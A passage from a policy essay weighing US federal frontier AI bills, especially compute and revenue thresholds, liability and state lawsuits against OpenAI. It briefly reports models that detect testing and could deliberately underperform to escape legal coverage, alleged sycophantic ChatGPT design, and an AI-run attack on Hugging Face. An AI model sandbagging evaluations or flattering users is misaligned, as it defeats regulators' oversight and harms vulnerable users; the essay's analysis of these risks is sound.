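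It also fits the Hugging Face attack poorly, because no outside user told the models to attack anyone. The firm could reply that OpenAI was the user because it was running the test, and that ordinary negligence law makes a careless company pay for the damage it causes. That is a good reply when the damage is limited and the company is rich enough to pay for it.

A developer's incentive to prevent harm falls further short as the possible damage grows, because a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a new model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is at most $500 million (1% of $50 billion), because it could not pay for the rest. If spending $2 billion would remove the risk, the public would want the developer to spend it, but its shareholders would save money on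 average by taking the chance.

Some of the firm's other suggestions would widen that gap. The firm asks lawmakers to consider caps on damages and a deadline after which nobody could sue over a product, and it wants each defendant to pay only for its own share of the fault. These changes could keep a startup from going bankrupt over a harm it only partly caused. But unless the caps made an exception for disasters, they would cut liability most in the cases the frontier bills are about.

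The threat of a lawsuit can prevent harm if companies believe it. Andreessen Horowitz admits that without money and skilled staff for enforcement, liability rules become "paper tigers". It adds that officials may then be tempted to regulate development instead, because they can verify compliance more easily than they can prosecute harmful conduct. The firm thinks officials should resist that temptation, but easier verification is also a decent reason for a government with few AI experts to want some development rules.

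### ChatGPT and the state lawsuits

Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that labor unions, consumer advocates and a commission of House Democrats rejected the June draft within hours of its release. Two safety groups also raised consumer protection concerns. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that state lawmakers had protected families for two decades while Congress stalled, and that the draft would stop them from dealing with new harms. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but complained that states had already done far more on child safety and consumer protection than the draft would.

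These critics objected both to the draft's preemption of state laws and to what it left out. Charlie Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal frontier safety framework so far, but judged that its preemption made it harmful on balance. Better preemption language could satisfy someone like Bullock without adding any duties for chatbot makers, but it would not satisfy a parent who wants a federal rule on how chatbots treat children. When the sponsors narrowed preemption in July, they addressed the first objection much more than the second.

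Some critics also distrust the focus on catastrophe. Barrett calls executives' warnings about it "a misdirection play" and faults Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman for talking as if they were passive witnesses to a danger that someone else should prevent. On this view, a bill that covered only catastrophic risk would let the companies choose which risks the law addresses. But Barrett also mentions the attack on Hugging Face, which was an actual incident rather than a warning.

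The best evidence for covering products came on October 14, when the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, each in their own state's courts. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) lists the states as Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it and spend more time with it. They also allege that the chatbot reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and in some cases encouraged people to harm themselves or others.

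The states accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about all this and want penalties, damages and court orders to change how ChatGPT works, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI answered that it already had parental controls, break reminders and protections suited to a user's age. It said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

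These are allegations, and OpenAI will contest them. If they are even partly true, the harm came from a finished product used by the ordinary people it was built for. The July FRONTIER Act would not address this harm. Even a hundred separate suicides would fall outside its definition of catastrophic risk, because they would not be a single incident and bad advice is not among the kinds of conduct it lists.

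The same lawsuits also support the other side's argument, because the states did not need an AI law to bring them. Consumer protection law forbids a business to deceive its customers, whatever it sells. But that protection is uneven. Eight states is far fewer than the 42 whose attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta. An order from an Iowa court might lead OpenAI to change ChatGPT for everyone, but it might not, and a smaller chatbot company might never attract an attorney general's attention.

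Lawsuits are also slow. The 2023 litigation began about three years before the ChatGPT suits. Levy (2026) reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that the ChatGPT suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety. A settlement that large should make other companies more careful, but it comes too late for a child who was 13 when the states sued and is nearly an adult now. A product rule could work sooner, for example by requiring companies to test a chatbot with simulated teenagers before offering it to real ones.

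According to Xinhua, some of the states want courts to restrict OpenAI's development of self-improving models unless it can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values. This would regulate development, and consumer protection law is an awkward way to do that. A judge would probably ask what an unreleased model has to do with OpenAI's statements to its customers. Still, the request suggests that officials who began with a harmful product also came to worry about how the company builds the next one.

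They have a point, because development and products are hard to separate. A chatbot's tendency to agree with people comes largely from its training, and the developer can measure it before release. Congress could keep the duties on a few large developers but require them to test for more kinds of harm, including encouragement of self-harm and harmful advice to minors. Such a law would cover much of what the states allege about ChatGPT, and products that other firms build on the same model would also get some of the benefit of the better training. It would still not cover a startup that took a model that passed the tests and instructed it to keep teenagers talking for hours.

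### Would a narrow bill crowd out a wider one?

Supporters of a narrow bill also argue that it could pass. In June, lawyers at Taft Stettinius & Hollister argued that the Great American AI Act draft might avoid the obstacles that had stalled federal privacy bills, because it focused on frontier developers and left most deployers alone. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) summarized their analysis.

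The narrow approach has had mixed results so far. It attracted sponsors from both parties, which many AI bills lack. But the June draft still met furious opposition, mainly over preemption, even though it left out most deployers. Congress also has not passed another narrow bill, the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in the fall of 2025. That bill would make developers submit their most advanced models for testing before deployment.

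A narrow law might affect products without regulating them. Taft expected developers' obligations to spread through vendor contracts and purchasing rules. For example, a bank might refuse to buy a loan tool unless the software firm could show that the underlying model had a current safety report. The bank would have more information, but the report would cover catastrophic risk rather than lending, and rejected applicants would gain no new rights.

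The opposing worry is that Congress might pass a frontier bill and then consider its work on AI finished. Members could tell voters they had acted. The largest developers would have the single national rule they wanted, and less reason to bargain over rules for chatbots or hiring. Carson's complaint about two decades of inaction on technology makes this fear reasonable, though nobody can show that a wider bill would otherwise have passed. King expects the opposite. He thinks lawmakers could later change the FRONTIER Act's thresholds, or the point in the supply chain where it applies, without changing the rest of it.

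Holding out for a broader bill also carries a risk. A senior policy manager at the Alliance for Secure AI warned in Fortune (2026) that the fight over preemption might derail federal action on safety while AI developers still had no clear legal obligations. Senate talks over a broader package collapsed in September. Their failure gives little support to the idea that a narrow bill is what prevents a broader one from passing, though one failed negotiation doesn't prove that a broader one can't pass.

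The fear of crowding out is most justified when a narrow federal bill also takes power away from the states, because a family hurt by a chatbot could then lose a state remedy without gaining a federal one. If states keep their product laws and their attorneys general can still sue, that family loses much less when a frontier bill passes, mostly some of Congress's attention. The objection is therefore weaker against the November and December bills, which leave stronger state laws in place, than it was against the June draft.

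## The computing-power test

The money tests in the FRONTIER Act apply only to a company that has already crossed a computing threshold. Under the July text from the U.S. House, a retailer with $600 billion in annual sales could use a quarter of that computing power to train a general-purpose model to run its stores, and it would have no obligations under the bill, however much it earned or spent on AI.

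Compute has a practical advantage as the first test for a duty that starts when training starts, because the developer can apply it at that point. A developer has to choose the size of a model and the amount of text before it reserves the chips, so it knows roughly how much computing power the run will take, but it can't know in advance what the model will be able to do.

The July bill doesn't clearly cover a model that is still being trained. It defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, but on the first day of a run the model has used almost none of them. The sensible reading is that the planned total matters, but a developer that planned for 2 × 10^26 operations and stopped at 5 × 10^25 could argue that it had never started on a frontier model. California's SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier models, avoids this ambiguity by covering a developer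 that "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, according to the text reproduced by the California Department of Technology.

### Estimating the size and cost of a run

The usual estimate for a language model is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or piece of a word. To process one token, a model does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterward takes about four more operations per parameter. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who later helped found Anthropic, popularized this estimate with colleagues in a 2020 paper on scaling laws.

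Many current models use only some of their parameters on each token, and the formula counts only these active parameters. Training a model with 1 trillion active parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.67 × 10^13 operations, or just over 10^26, which makes it a frontier model. Training it on 16.6 trillion tokens would take 9.96 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold, though users could not tell the two models apart. A model with 100 billion active parameters takes 2.4 × 10^25 operations, about a quarter of the threshold, even when it is trained on 40 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as the larger model.

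The cost of such runs depends on the chips. Nvidia's H100, an older AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, and a well-run training job might get 40% of that. At this rate, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours, or 58 days on 50,000 chips. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, the run costs about $140 million. Newer chips and 8-bit arithmetic could reduce that to perhaps $50 million. So a reasonable guess for late 2026 is $50 million to $150 million for a run of 10^26 operations, and a tenth of that for 10^25. These figures leave out salaries, failed runs and earlier experiments, which can easily cost more than the final run.

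(The law counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. Changing the precision can therefore cut the cost of a run a lot without moving it any closer to the threshold or further away.)

A $100 million run is not much money for a frontier company. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, so the run would be about 1% of that quarter's spending. The same run would have been about 23% of the $433 million Anthropic spent in all of 2023.

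The cost of training falls in two ways. Chips improve, so each operation gets cheaper and more companies can afford to reach a fixed threshold. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that a dollar buys around 30% more operations each year. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost about $46 million after three years, although a chip shortage can raise rental prices. Training methods also improve, so a developer needs fewer operations to reach the same ability, and capable models can fall below the threshold. If methods became three times as efficient every year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in a little over two years.

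### From an executive order to the federal bills

The 10^26 threshold entered US policy in October 2023, when President Biden's executive order on AI required companies to tell the government about training runs above it. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, and 10^26 applied only until the Secretary defined them. The order also set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but lawmakers had already started copying the 10^26 threshold.

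The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses a threshold of 10^25 training operations for a different purpose. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties, but the developer can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and can change the threshold.

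California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, set a threshold of 10^26 training operations and a minimum training cost of $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous as the ones it covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which also uses 10^26. In that law's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. New York's RAISE Act uses 10^26 as well, and Illinois has since enacted a frontier law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists a high training threshold as a common feature of US bills.

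The FRONTIER Act's definition follows SB 53 almost word for word. Anthropic's October draft instead uses a computing-power threshold of 10^25, which led to a separate dispute over smaller developers.

In 2023, 10^26 was a round number somewhat above the largest known training runs, which made it a good way to cover the next generation of models and leave existing ones alone. Nobody derived it from evidence that models become dangerous at that size. The original reasoning gets weaker each year that the number stays the same.

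### What counts toward the total

The July bill's computing-power total includes the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that a developer does after the original training run. Reinforcement learning now accounts for much of what a model can do, and without this rule a developer could stay under the threshold by keeping the original run small and doing the rest of the training afterward.

The 100-billion-parameter model above would need another 7.6 × 10^25 operations to reach the threshold. In reinforcement learning, a model uses about two operations per parameter to write each token of an attempt, and about six more to learn from it. At that rate, the model would have to write and learn from around 95 trillion tokens, more than double the amount of text it was first trained on. That is a lot, but plausible for a company with Anthropic's budget.

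Updates can also push the total over the threshold. Suppose a base model took 7 × 10^25 operations to train. Reinforcement learning adds 2 × 10^25, and a later round of training adds 1.5 × 10^25, for a total of 1.05 × 10^26. The model becomes a frontier model with that last update, which may be minor. But if the developer had made the two additions to separate copies of the base model, the copies would total 9 × 10^25 and 8.5 × 10^25, and neither would be a frontier model. A developer that wanted to stay below the threshold could sometimes arrange its work this way.

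The bill has no rule for compute spent on other models that help with the training. Developers often use a large "teacher" model to write text, called synthetic data, for training a smaller model. Suppose the teacher has 1 trillion active parameters and took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. It would use about 10^25 more operations to write 5 trillion tokens. Training the smaller model on that text and other data then takes 2.4 × 10^25 operations.

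| What the law counts | Total for the smaller model | Frontier model? |
|---|---|---|
| Its own training only | 2.4 × 10^25 | No |
| Its own training and the writing of the synthetic data | 3.4 × 10^25 | No |
| Both of these and the teacher's training | 3.34 × 10^26 | Yes |

The narrowest count is the most likely reading of the July bill, because running a teacher model isn't training the student model. An agency could try to use the middle count, since the bill introduces its list with "includes", which may leave room for more. The preamble to the EU's act expressly counts synthetic data generation. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 took another approach by also covering any model distilled from a frontier model (trained to imitate it) if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute.

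The FRONTIER Act's sponsors knew about distillation, since the bill lets an emergency order against one model extend to later models trained largely on its outputs. A court might infer from this that they left distilled models out of the definition on purpose. One decent reason to leave them out is that, if the computing power used to train the original model counted, a few students who trained a tiny model on a few thousand answers from a frontier model would be a frontier developer. A cost minimum like New York's avoids that result.

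### Claude models below the threshold

On December 4, Anthropic disclosed that many of its best models fall below the threshold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and that outsiders' estimates had typically been too high. McCandlish, the company's chief architect, posted the same day that many of the models had used far less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by 机器之心, a Chinese technology news site. Anthropic's count includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first run, as backslashN (2026) noted on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform*, so the legal way of counting would not push these models over the threshold.

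"Most" suggests that at least one model went over. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in backslashN's thread, guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations, that Opus 5.5 probably did too, and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 did not. If he is right, Anthropic is a frontier developer, and it is far too big to avoid the heavier duties. But almost every duty in the July bill concerns frontier models, so few would apply to Anthropic's other models.

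| Duty in the July bill | Does it extend to a covered company's model below 10^26? |
|---|---|
| Registration with the Commerce Department | The company registers, but the filing says little about any model |
| Safety framework and its yearly audit | No; the framework must apply to "each frontier model" |
| Public report at release | No |
| Summary of risks from internal use | No |
| Incident report within 72 hours | No |
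| Assessment by an IVO | Only indirectly, through the company's general governance |
| Emergency order | Apparently not, since a catastrophic risk has to come from a frontier model |

If thieves stole the weights of a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, the developer would not have to report the theft, even if the model were better at cyberattacks than the developer's registered frontier model. OpenAI also would not have had to report the attack on Hugging Face if the models behind it had been trained with that many operations.

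The computing-power test can also cover a weaker model while missing a stronger one. Anthropic scores models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. 机器之心 reports that Opus 5.5 scored 177.4 in September, against 174.6 for Fable 5.1 in August. If Opus 5.5 was below the threshold and Fable 5.1 was above it, the law would require a safety framework for Fable 5.1 but not for the higher-scoring Opus 5.5. Nesov thinks both were above the threshold.

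A developer could voluntarily extend its framework to every model, and a cautious one probably would. But it would be odd for Congress to rely on that, since the bill is meant to stop the reliance on voluntary plans.

Congress could fix this part of the problem in one sentence, by applying the framework to all of a covered developer's general-purpose models that are about as capable as its frontier models. That would be a step toward entity-based regulation, which first identifies the companies to regulate and then covers everything risky they do. Small, old and specialized models would remain exempt.

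That sentence would not help with a company that never exceeds the computing threshold. Kaplan expects that, as AI makes research more productive, a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations on one run, even if it didn't limit its pace. Such a company would not be a frontier developer under the bill, whatever its revenue. Kaplan thinks compute would still be perhaps the most important resource in AI research. The company would need huge amounts for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, but it could spread them over many runs, and the bill applies the threshold to each model separately.

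A developer planning a training run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations could also stay just under the threshold by cutting about a tenth of the training text, and the model would lose very little ability.

There is a case that the threshold is still useful. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that training methods new in 2026 cut the computing power needed by roughly a factor of three. Matching Fable 5 would then still take about 10^26 operations, and beating it would take more. Nesov also expects the big run that Anthropic has postponed to January 2027 to use around 1.5 × 10^27, fifteen times the threshold. If each leading developer keeps training at least one very large model, the test will keep identifying the right companies for a while. But Nesov had earlier put Opus 4 at 3 × 10^26 and now guesses about a quarter of that. The best-informed outsiders have overestimated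 the computing power used, which makes the threshold look more effective than it is.

### A threshold that can only go up

Under the July bill, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security may "by regulation increase" the compute threshold. The Under Secretary may also raise the money thresholds this way, but nothing in the bill allows any of these thresholds to be lowered.

The rule against lowering the threshold is hard to reconcile with the instructions that follow it. The Under Secretary must set each threshold at the level that best covers the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leaves out the rest. In setting them, the office must consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the threshold because they let developers build dangerous models with less compute. If the office found in 2028 that models trained with 3 × 10^25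 operations could help someone make a pathogen, it still could not set the threshold below 10^26.

The office would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and publish its decision on "whether an increase is warranted". If Congress enacted the bill in January 2027, the first review would be due by January 2029. If efficiency tripled each year, abilities that needed 10^26 operations at enactment would need about 1.1 × 10^25 by then. An increase would take at least 180 days to come into force, which would give the public some warning.

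Mistakes would be hard to undo. Suppose the office raised the threshold to 10^27 because chips had become cheap and too many harmless companies were crossing the old one. If it later wanted to return to 10^26, it could perhaps repeal its own regulation, though a developer might sue, arguing that the statute only permits increases. Only Congress could lower the threshold below 10^26.

Startups and their investors worry that an agency will start with five companies and end with five hundred, and the one-way rule prevents the agency from doing this by lowering the threshold. It also leaves the decision to regulate more companies to elected members of Congress. Some dangers also shrink with time, because once defenders have used a model to find and patch the flaws it can exploit, the next model of that strength does less harm. These are good reasons to make a decrease harder than an increase,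 for instance by requiring published evidence and a long notice period, but weaker reasons to forbid a decrease, given how slowly Congress has moved on AI so far.

California lawmakers have handled this differently. According to LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*, a draft of SB 1047 would have had a state agency update the definition of a covered model every year, subject to a board's approval. A 2025 version of SB 53 let the attorney general update the definition of a "large developer" by rule, according to a California Assembly analysis. Under the final SB 53, the Department of Technology only recommends changes, which can broaden or narrow the definition, and the legislature decides. The recommendations are yearly, with the first due by January 1, 2027.

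The federal threshold would also affect California's. SB 53 directs the department to align its recommended definitions with federal ones as far as the state law's purposes allow. If the federal threshold rose to 10^27, the department would have to either recommend the same threshold or explain why SB 53's purposes required a stricter one.

The November revision of the FRONTIER Act adds recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). If the revision keeps the July definition of a frontier model, a developer whose AI systems were redesigning their own successors would have duties about that risk only for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. But Kaplan expects self-improvement to make smaller training runs sufficient, so the revision would need a lower threshold or a second test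 to cover this risk in smaller systems.

### Measuring ability instead

An alternative is to test what a model can do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that developers agree on voluntary limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training, so a lower loss is better. A legislature could use the same measure in a coverage rule. Developers can measure the loss before reinforcement learning begins, and it falls when methods improve as well as when compute grows.

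Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor limit, because it doesn't register what reinforcement learning adds. For example, 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, while o3 had a worse loss, 0.902, and scored 149. A rule covering models with a loss below 0.89 would have applied to GPT-4.5 but not to o3, the more capable model. A developer could also make its loss look worse at almost no cost, for example by changing how it ends the first stage of training, because customers don't pay for low loss. The two companies also measure loss on different text, so their numbers can't be compared directly.

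A capability index taken after training avoids most of this. A developer can score low only by selling a worse product or cheating on the test, and auditors have a fair chance of catching the cheating. But a threshold on such an index could also exclude a model that falls just short. At 170, it would cover Fable 5.1 but miss Fable 5, which scored 169.9. The score also depends on how the tester sets up the model. Anthropic ran its own models at their best internal settings and OpenAI's at the public ones. Nor does a high general score mean that a model is dangerous, since one that is excellent at contract law but very poor at biology might score well without raising safety concerns.

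Some models can also detect when they are being tested, and such a model could in principle deliberately underperform on a test that decides whether the law applies to it. Of four recent Claude models that Anthropic compared, Fable 5.2 scored highest on detecting tests.

SB 53 lists three practical qualities that the Department of Technology must consider in a definition, and they are a fair standard for comparing compute with benchmarks. Compute is much better for letting developers know in advance whether the law will cover them, and it is also simpler. Its advantage on the third quality, whether outsiders can check the answer, is smaller than it once seemed. Outsiders who tried to estimate the compute behind Claude got it wrong for years, whereas anyone with an account can run a benchmark on a released model. For unreleased models, outsiders need access to the company under either approach.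 In November, Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3, well above the 179.4 of its best public one, and nobody outside could have measured that without the company's help.

A legislature could also let an agency define which AI capabilities trigger coverage. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, lists 10^26 operations among several measures of a company's scale, including its valuation and its spending on AI research, and lets a new commission adjust the number. To be covered, a company must also control AI systems that exceed a capability threshold, which the commission would define, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026). This approach is flexible, but a developer would not know whether it was covered until the commission defined that threshold, and the commission would need to hire people who can test frontier models.

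In November, advisers to Newsom recommended baseline safety standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Such standards would remove the risk of missing a capable model, but they would also apply to thousands of firms that will never build one.

Combining the compute and capability tests looks better than using either alone. A developer can tell from its planned compute on the first day of training that it has to prepare, and capability tests can then be used to determine which of its models need the full set of precautions. If any model within five points of a developer's best frontier model also counted as a frontier model, Opus 5.5 would be covered alongside Fable 5.2, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 140.5, would not. To cover a company that stays under 10^26 altogether, the Under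 Secretary would need something like the European Commission's power to designate a model based on evidence of its capabilities. A power limited to individual models, with published reasons and a right of appeal, should worry startups less than a power to lower the threshold for everyone.

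## The revenue threshold: where $500 million came from and how it works

A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations has some duties under California, New York and Illinois law regardless of its revenue. The heavier duties, such as publishing and following a safety framework, apply only if the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The June draft of the Great American AI Act used the same threshold. California settled on that figure between July and September 2025. Its legislators explained why they wanted to spare smaller companies, but not why they chose $500 million.

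### From training costs to revenue

The earlier state bills based their thresholds on what a developer spent on training. California's SB 1047 set a minimum training cost of $100 million, and the first version of New York's RAISE Act was similar. That version, published by the New York State Senate, defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power. A large developer was one that had spent more than $100 million in total on training such models. Neither definition included revenue, so a laboratory with no customers could have been subject to every duty in the bill.

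The trouble with a training-cost test is that someone has to price the computing power. New York's text left that estimate to the developer, using average US cloud prices at the start of training, "as reasonably assessed by the person doing the training". If an H100 chip rents for $1.40 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs $97 million and the bill would not have applied, but at $1.50 an hour the same run costs $104 million and it would have.

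A cost test also covers fewer developers as computing gets cheaper, while a fixed revenue test covers more as inflation and the growth of the AI business push companies' revenue above the threshold.

In July 2025, Anthropic proposed a transparency framework that would have covered companies with annual revenue "on the order of $100 million", or with research or capital spending of around $1 billion a year, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* (2025). The threshold in California's SB 53 was then based only on computing power. Nine days later, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, had agreed to add a revenue threshold of $100 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the July hearing, credits the figure to Anthropic and says the reason for it was to avoid "undue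 burdens on smaller startups". The committee took only the revenue threshold from Anthropic's proposal, and its discussion of the change doesn't mention the spending threshold.

The committee presented the revenue test as an answer to criticism from the expert group that Governor Newsom had convened after vetoing SB 1047. The group had called computing power an imperfect basis for coverage and suggested using it, if at all, as a first filter. But the revenue test is a general test of a developer's size, and the group had called such tests "generally undesirable".

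The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) shows that the figure was $500 million by September 2. The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists the increase among several changes made "to address opposition concerns", but does not say who asked for $500 million or how anyone arrived at it. Wiener came closest to giving a reason at the September 11 hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). He said that companies above the line were typically the ones deploying these massive models, and that he didn't want to put the same obligations on startups as on "a Google or a Meta or an OpenAI". His reasoning supports a threshold somewhere between a startup and Google, but it would support $300 million or $1 billion equally well.

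The September changes increased the bill's duties for a company with $50 million in revenue and reduced them for one with $300 million. Under the July amendments, a developer with less than $100 million in revenue would have had no duties. The final version requires every frontier developer to publish a short report on each new model and to report critical safety incidents.

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). New York then dropped its training-cost test. A 2026 amending bill, published by the New York State Senate, repealed the first text and adopted California's definition of a large frontier developer almost word for word. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety and Transparency Law for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The Illinois law uses the same two thresholds, 10^26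 operations and $500 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| Text | Money test |
|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | More than $100 million to train the model |
| New York RAISE Act, first text (2025) | More than $100 million in total on computing power for frontier models |
| Anthropic's proposal (July 2025) | About $100 million in revenue, or about $1 billion in research or capital spending |
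| California SB 53, July 2025 amendments | More than $100 million in revenue |
| California SB 53, as signed (September 2025) | More than $500 million in revenue, with affiliates |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended (2026) | The same |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | The same |
| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | More than $500 million for a large developer; more than $50 million for any frontier developer |

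Another law firm's note, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, calls the three states' threshold definitions "materially identical". Matching thresholds have some value even if the number is arbitrary, because a company operating in all three states needs to work out its status only once. The aim of matching state law probably explains the federal figure too. The FAQ from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan says that the June draft would "federalize" the three state laws, and gives no separate argument for $500 million. The draft's $50 million floor was new, since the state laws have no revenue test for ordinary frontier developers, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out. The July FRONTIER Act dropped that floor and added a spending test and a higher tier.

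### What counts as revenue

The codified text of SB 53, as published on Counsel Stack, defines a large frontier developer as one that "together with its affiliates collectively had annual gross revenues" above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Gross revenue is what a business takes in before subtracting any costs, so a company that sold $600 million of AI services would exceed the threshold even if it lost $2 billion.

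According to the essay *More on SB 53*, the law counts company-wide revenue, not just revenue from AI, so a supermarket group's grocery sales count in full if the group trains a frontier model. Money from investors doesn't count, because selling shares isn't revenue under ordinary accounting, so a laboratory could raise $4 billion in a year and report no revenue.

SB 53 does not define gross revenue, and accountants can reach different totals for the same business. Suppose customers pay $600 million for a developer's model through a cloud company's website, and the cloud company keeps a quarter. The developer qualifies as a large developer if it counts the full $600 million as revenue, but not if it counts only the $450 million it received. Accounting standards have rules for choosing between these methods, but the result depends on the details of the contract the two companies write.

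Sales within a corporate group cause a similar problem. Suppose a laboratory earns $300 million, of which $250 million comes from its own parent, and the parent earns $350 million from outside customers. Adding the two companies' revenues gives $650 million. Consolidated accounts, which leave out sales between members of a group, would show only $400 million. The word "collectively" doesn't settle which total counts. Few frontier developers will be close enough to the threshold for this to matter, but a rule meant to be simple should probably specify one.

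### Rich parents and independent laboratories

An affiliate is any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner, whether directly or through other companies. The table applies the rule to five hypothetical laboratories that have each trained the same model with 2 × 10^26 operations.

| Laboratory | Its own revenue | Affiliates' revenue | Large frontier developer? |
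|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary of a supermarket group | $5 million | $30 billion | Yes |
| Independent, with $4 billion from investors who don't control it | $5 million | None | No |
| Controlled by an investment fund that also controls a hotel chain | $5 million | $2 billion | Yes |
| Independent, selling to businesses | $510 million | None | Yes |
| Independent, after losing some customers | $480 million | None | No, from the following January |

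The supermarket's laboratory and the independent one with $4 billion could have the same staff, chips and safety problems. Under SB 53, the supermarket's laboratory must publish and follow a safety framework and regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use. The independent laboratory has to publish only basic facts when it releases the model, such as the languages it supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. It does not have to publish any test results. Under the June federal draft, the independent laboratory would not have counted as a frontier developer, because its revenue is below $50 million.

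There are two good reasons to count affiliates' revenue. First, without the rule, a company with $900 million in sales could move its researchers into one subsidiary and its customers into another, leaving the subsidiary that trained the models with almost no revenue. Second, a parent company that can fund a training run can also fund a safety team.

The difficult cases involve partial ownership. SB 53 doesn't define control. Federal securities rules define it as the power to direct a company's management and policies through shares, a contract or some other means. If a court used that definition, an investor with 51% of a laboratory's votes would almost certainly be an affiliate, while one with 30% of the shares and no say over the laboratory's managers probably would not be, even if it was a cloud company that supplied every chip the laboratory used.

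There may be another gap if a laboratory sells its model instead of the whole company. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained" a frontier model or started to. If the independent laboratory sold its finished model and all the rights to a company with $10 billion in revenue, the buyer would not have trained a frontier model, and the seller would still be below the revenue threshold. On its face, SB 53 would then give nobody the heavier duties for that model, at least until the buyer trained it further. New York's first text treated a buyer of the full rights as the developer, but New York dropped that sentence when it switched to California's definitions.

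### A year behind

Because the threshold is based on revenue from the preceding calendar year, a developer's status can change only on January 1. This makes planning easier, but a fast-growing company can stay in the lower tier for a long time.

If a developer's sales grow steadily at a rate of tenfold a year and it takes in $499 million in its first year, it will take in almost $5 billion in its second. The law will still treat it as a small developer throughout that second year, even though its sales will be running at nearly $13 billion a year by December.

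Anthropic has grown this quickly. In 2025 Fortune reported that the company was on track to finish the year with sales running at close to $10 billion annually, more than ten times what it had made in 2024. In a 2026 funding announcement, Anthropic put the rate at over $47 billion. The delay did not help Anthropic, because it was far above $500 million before the state laws took effect. But the next company to grow that quickly would benefit, and the delay could cover the months when it was hiring and releasing models fastest.

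Congress could easily fix this by also covering a developer once its revenue in any three months passed $125 million, a quarter of the annual figure. The developer in the example would pass that amount by the last quarter of the first year. A seasonal business might then qualify after one good quarter, but frontier developers are not seasonal businesses.

### Can smaller companies afford the duties?

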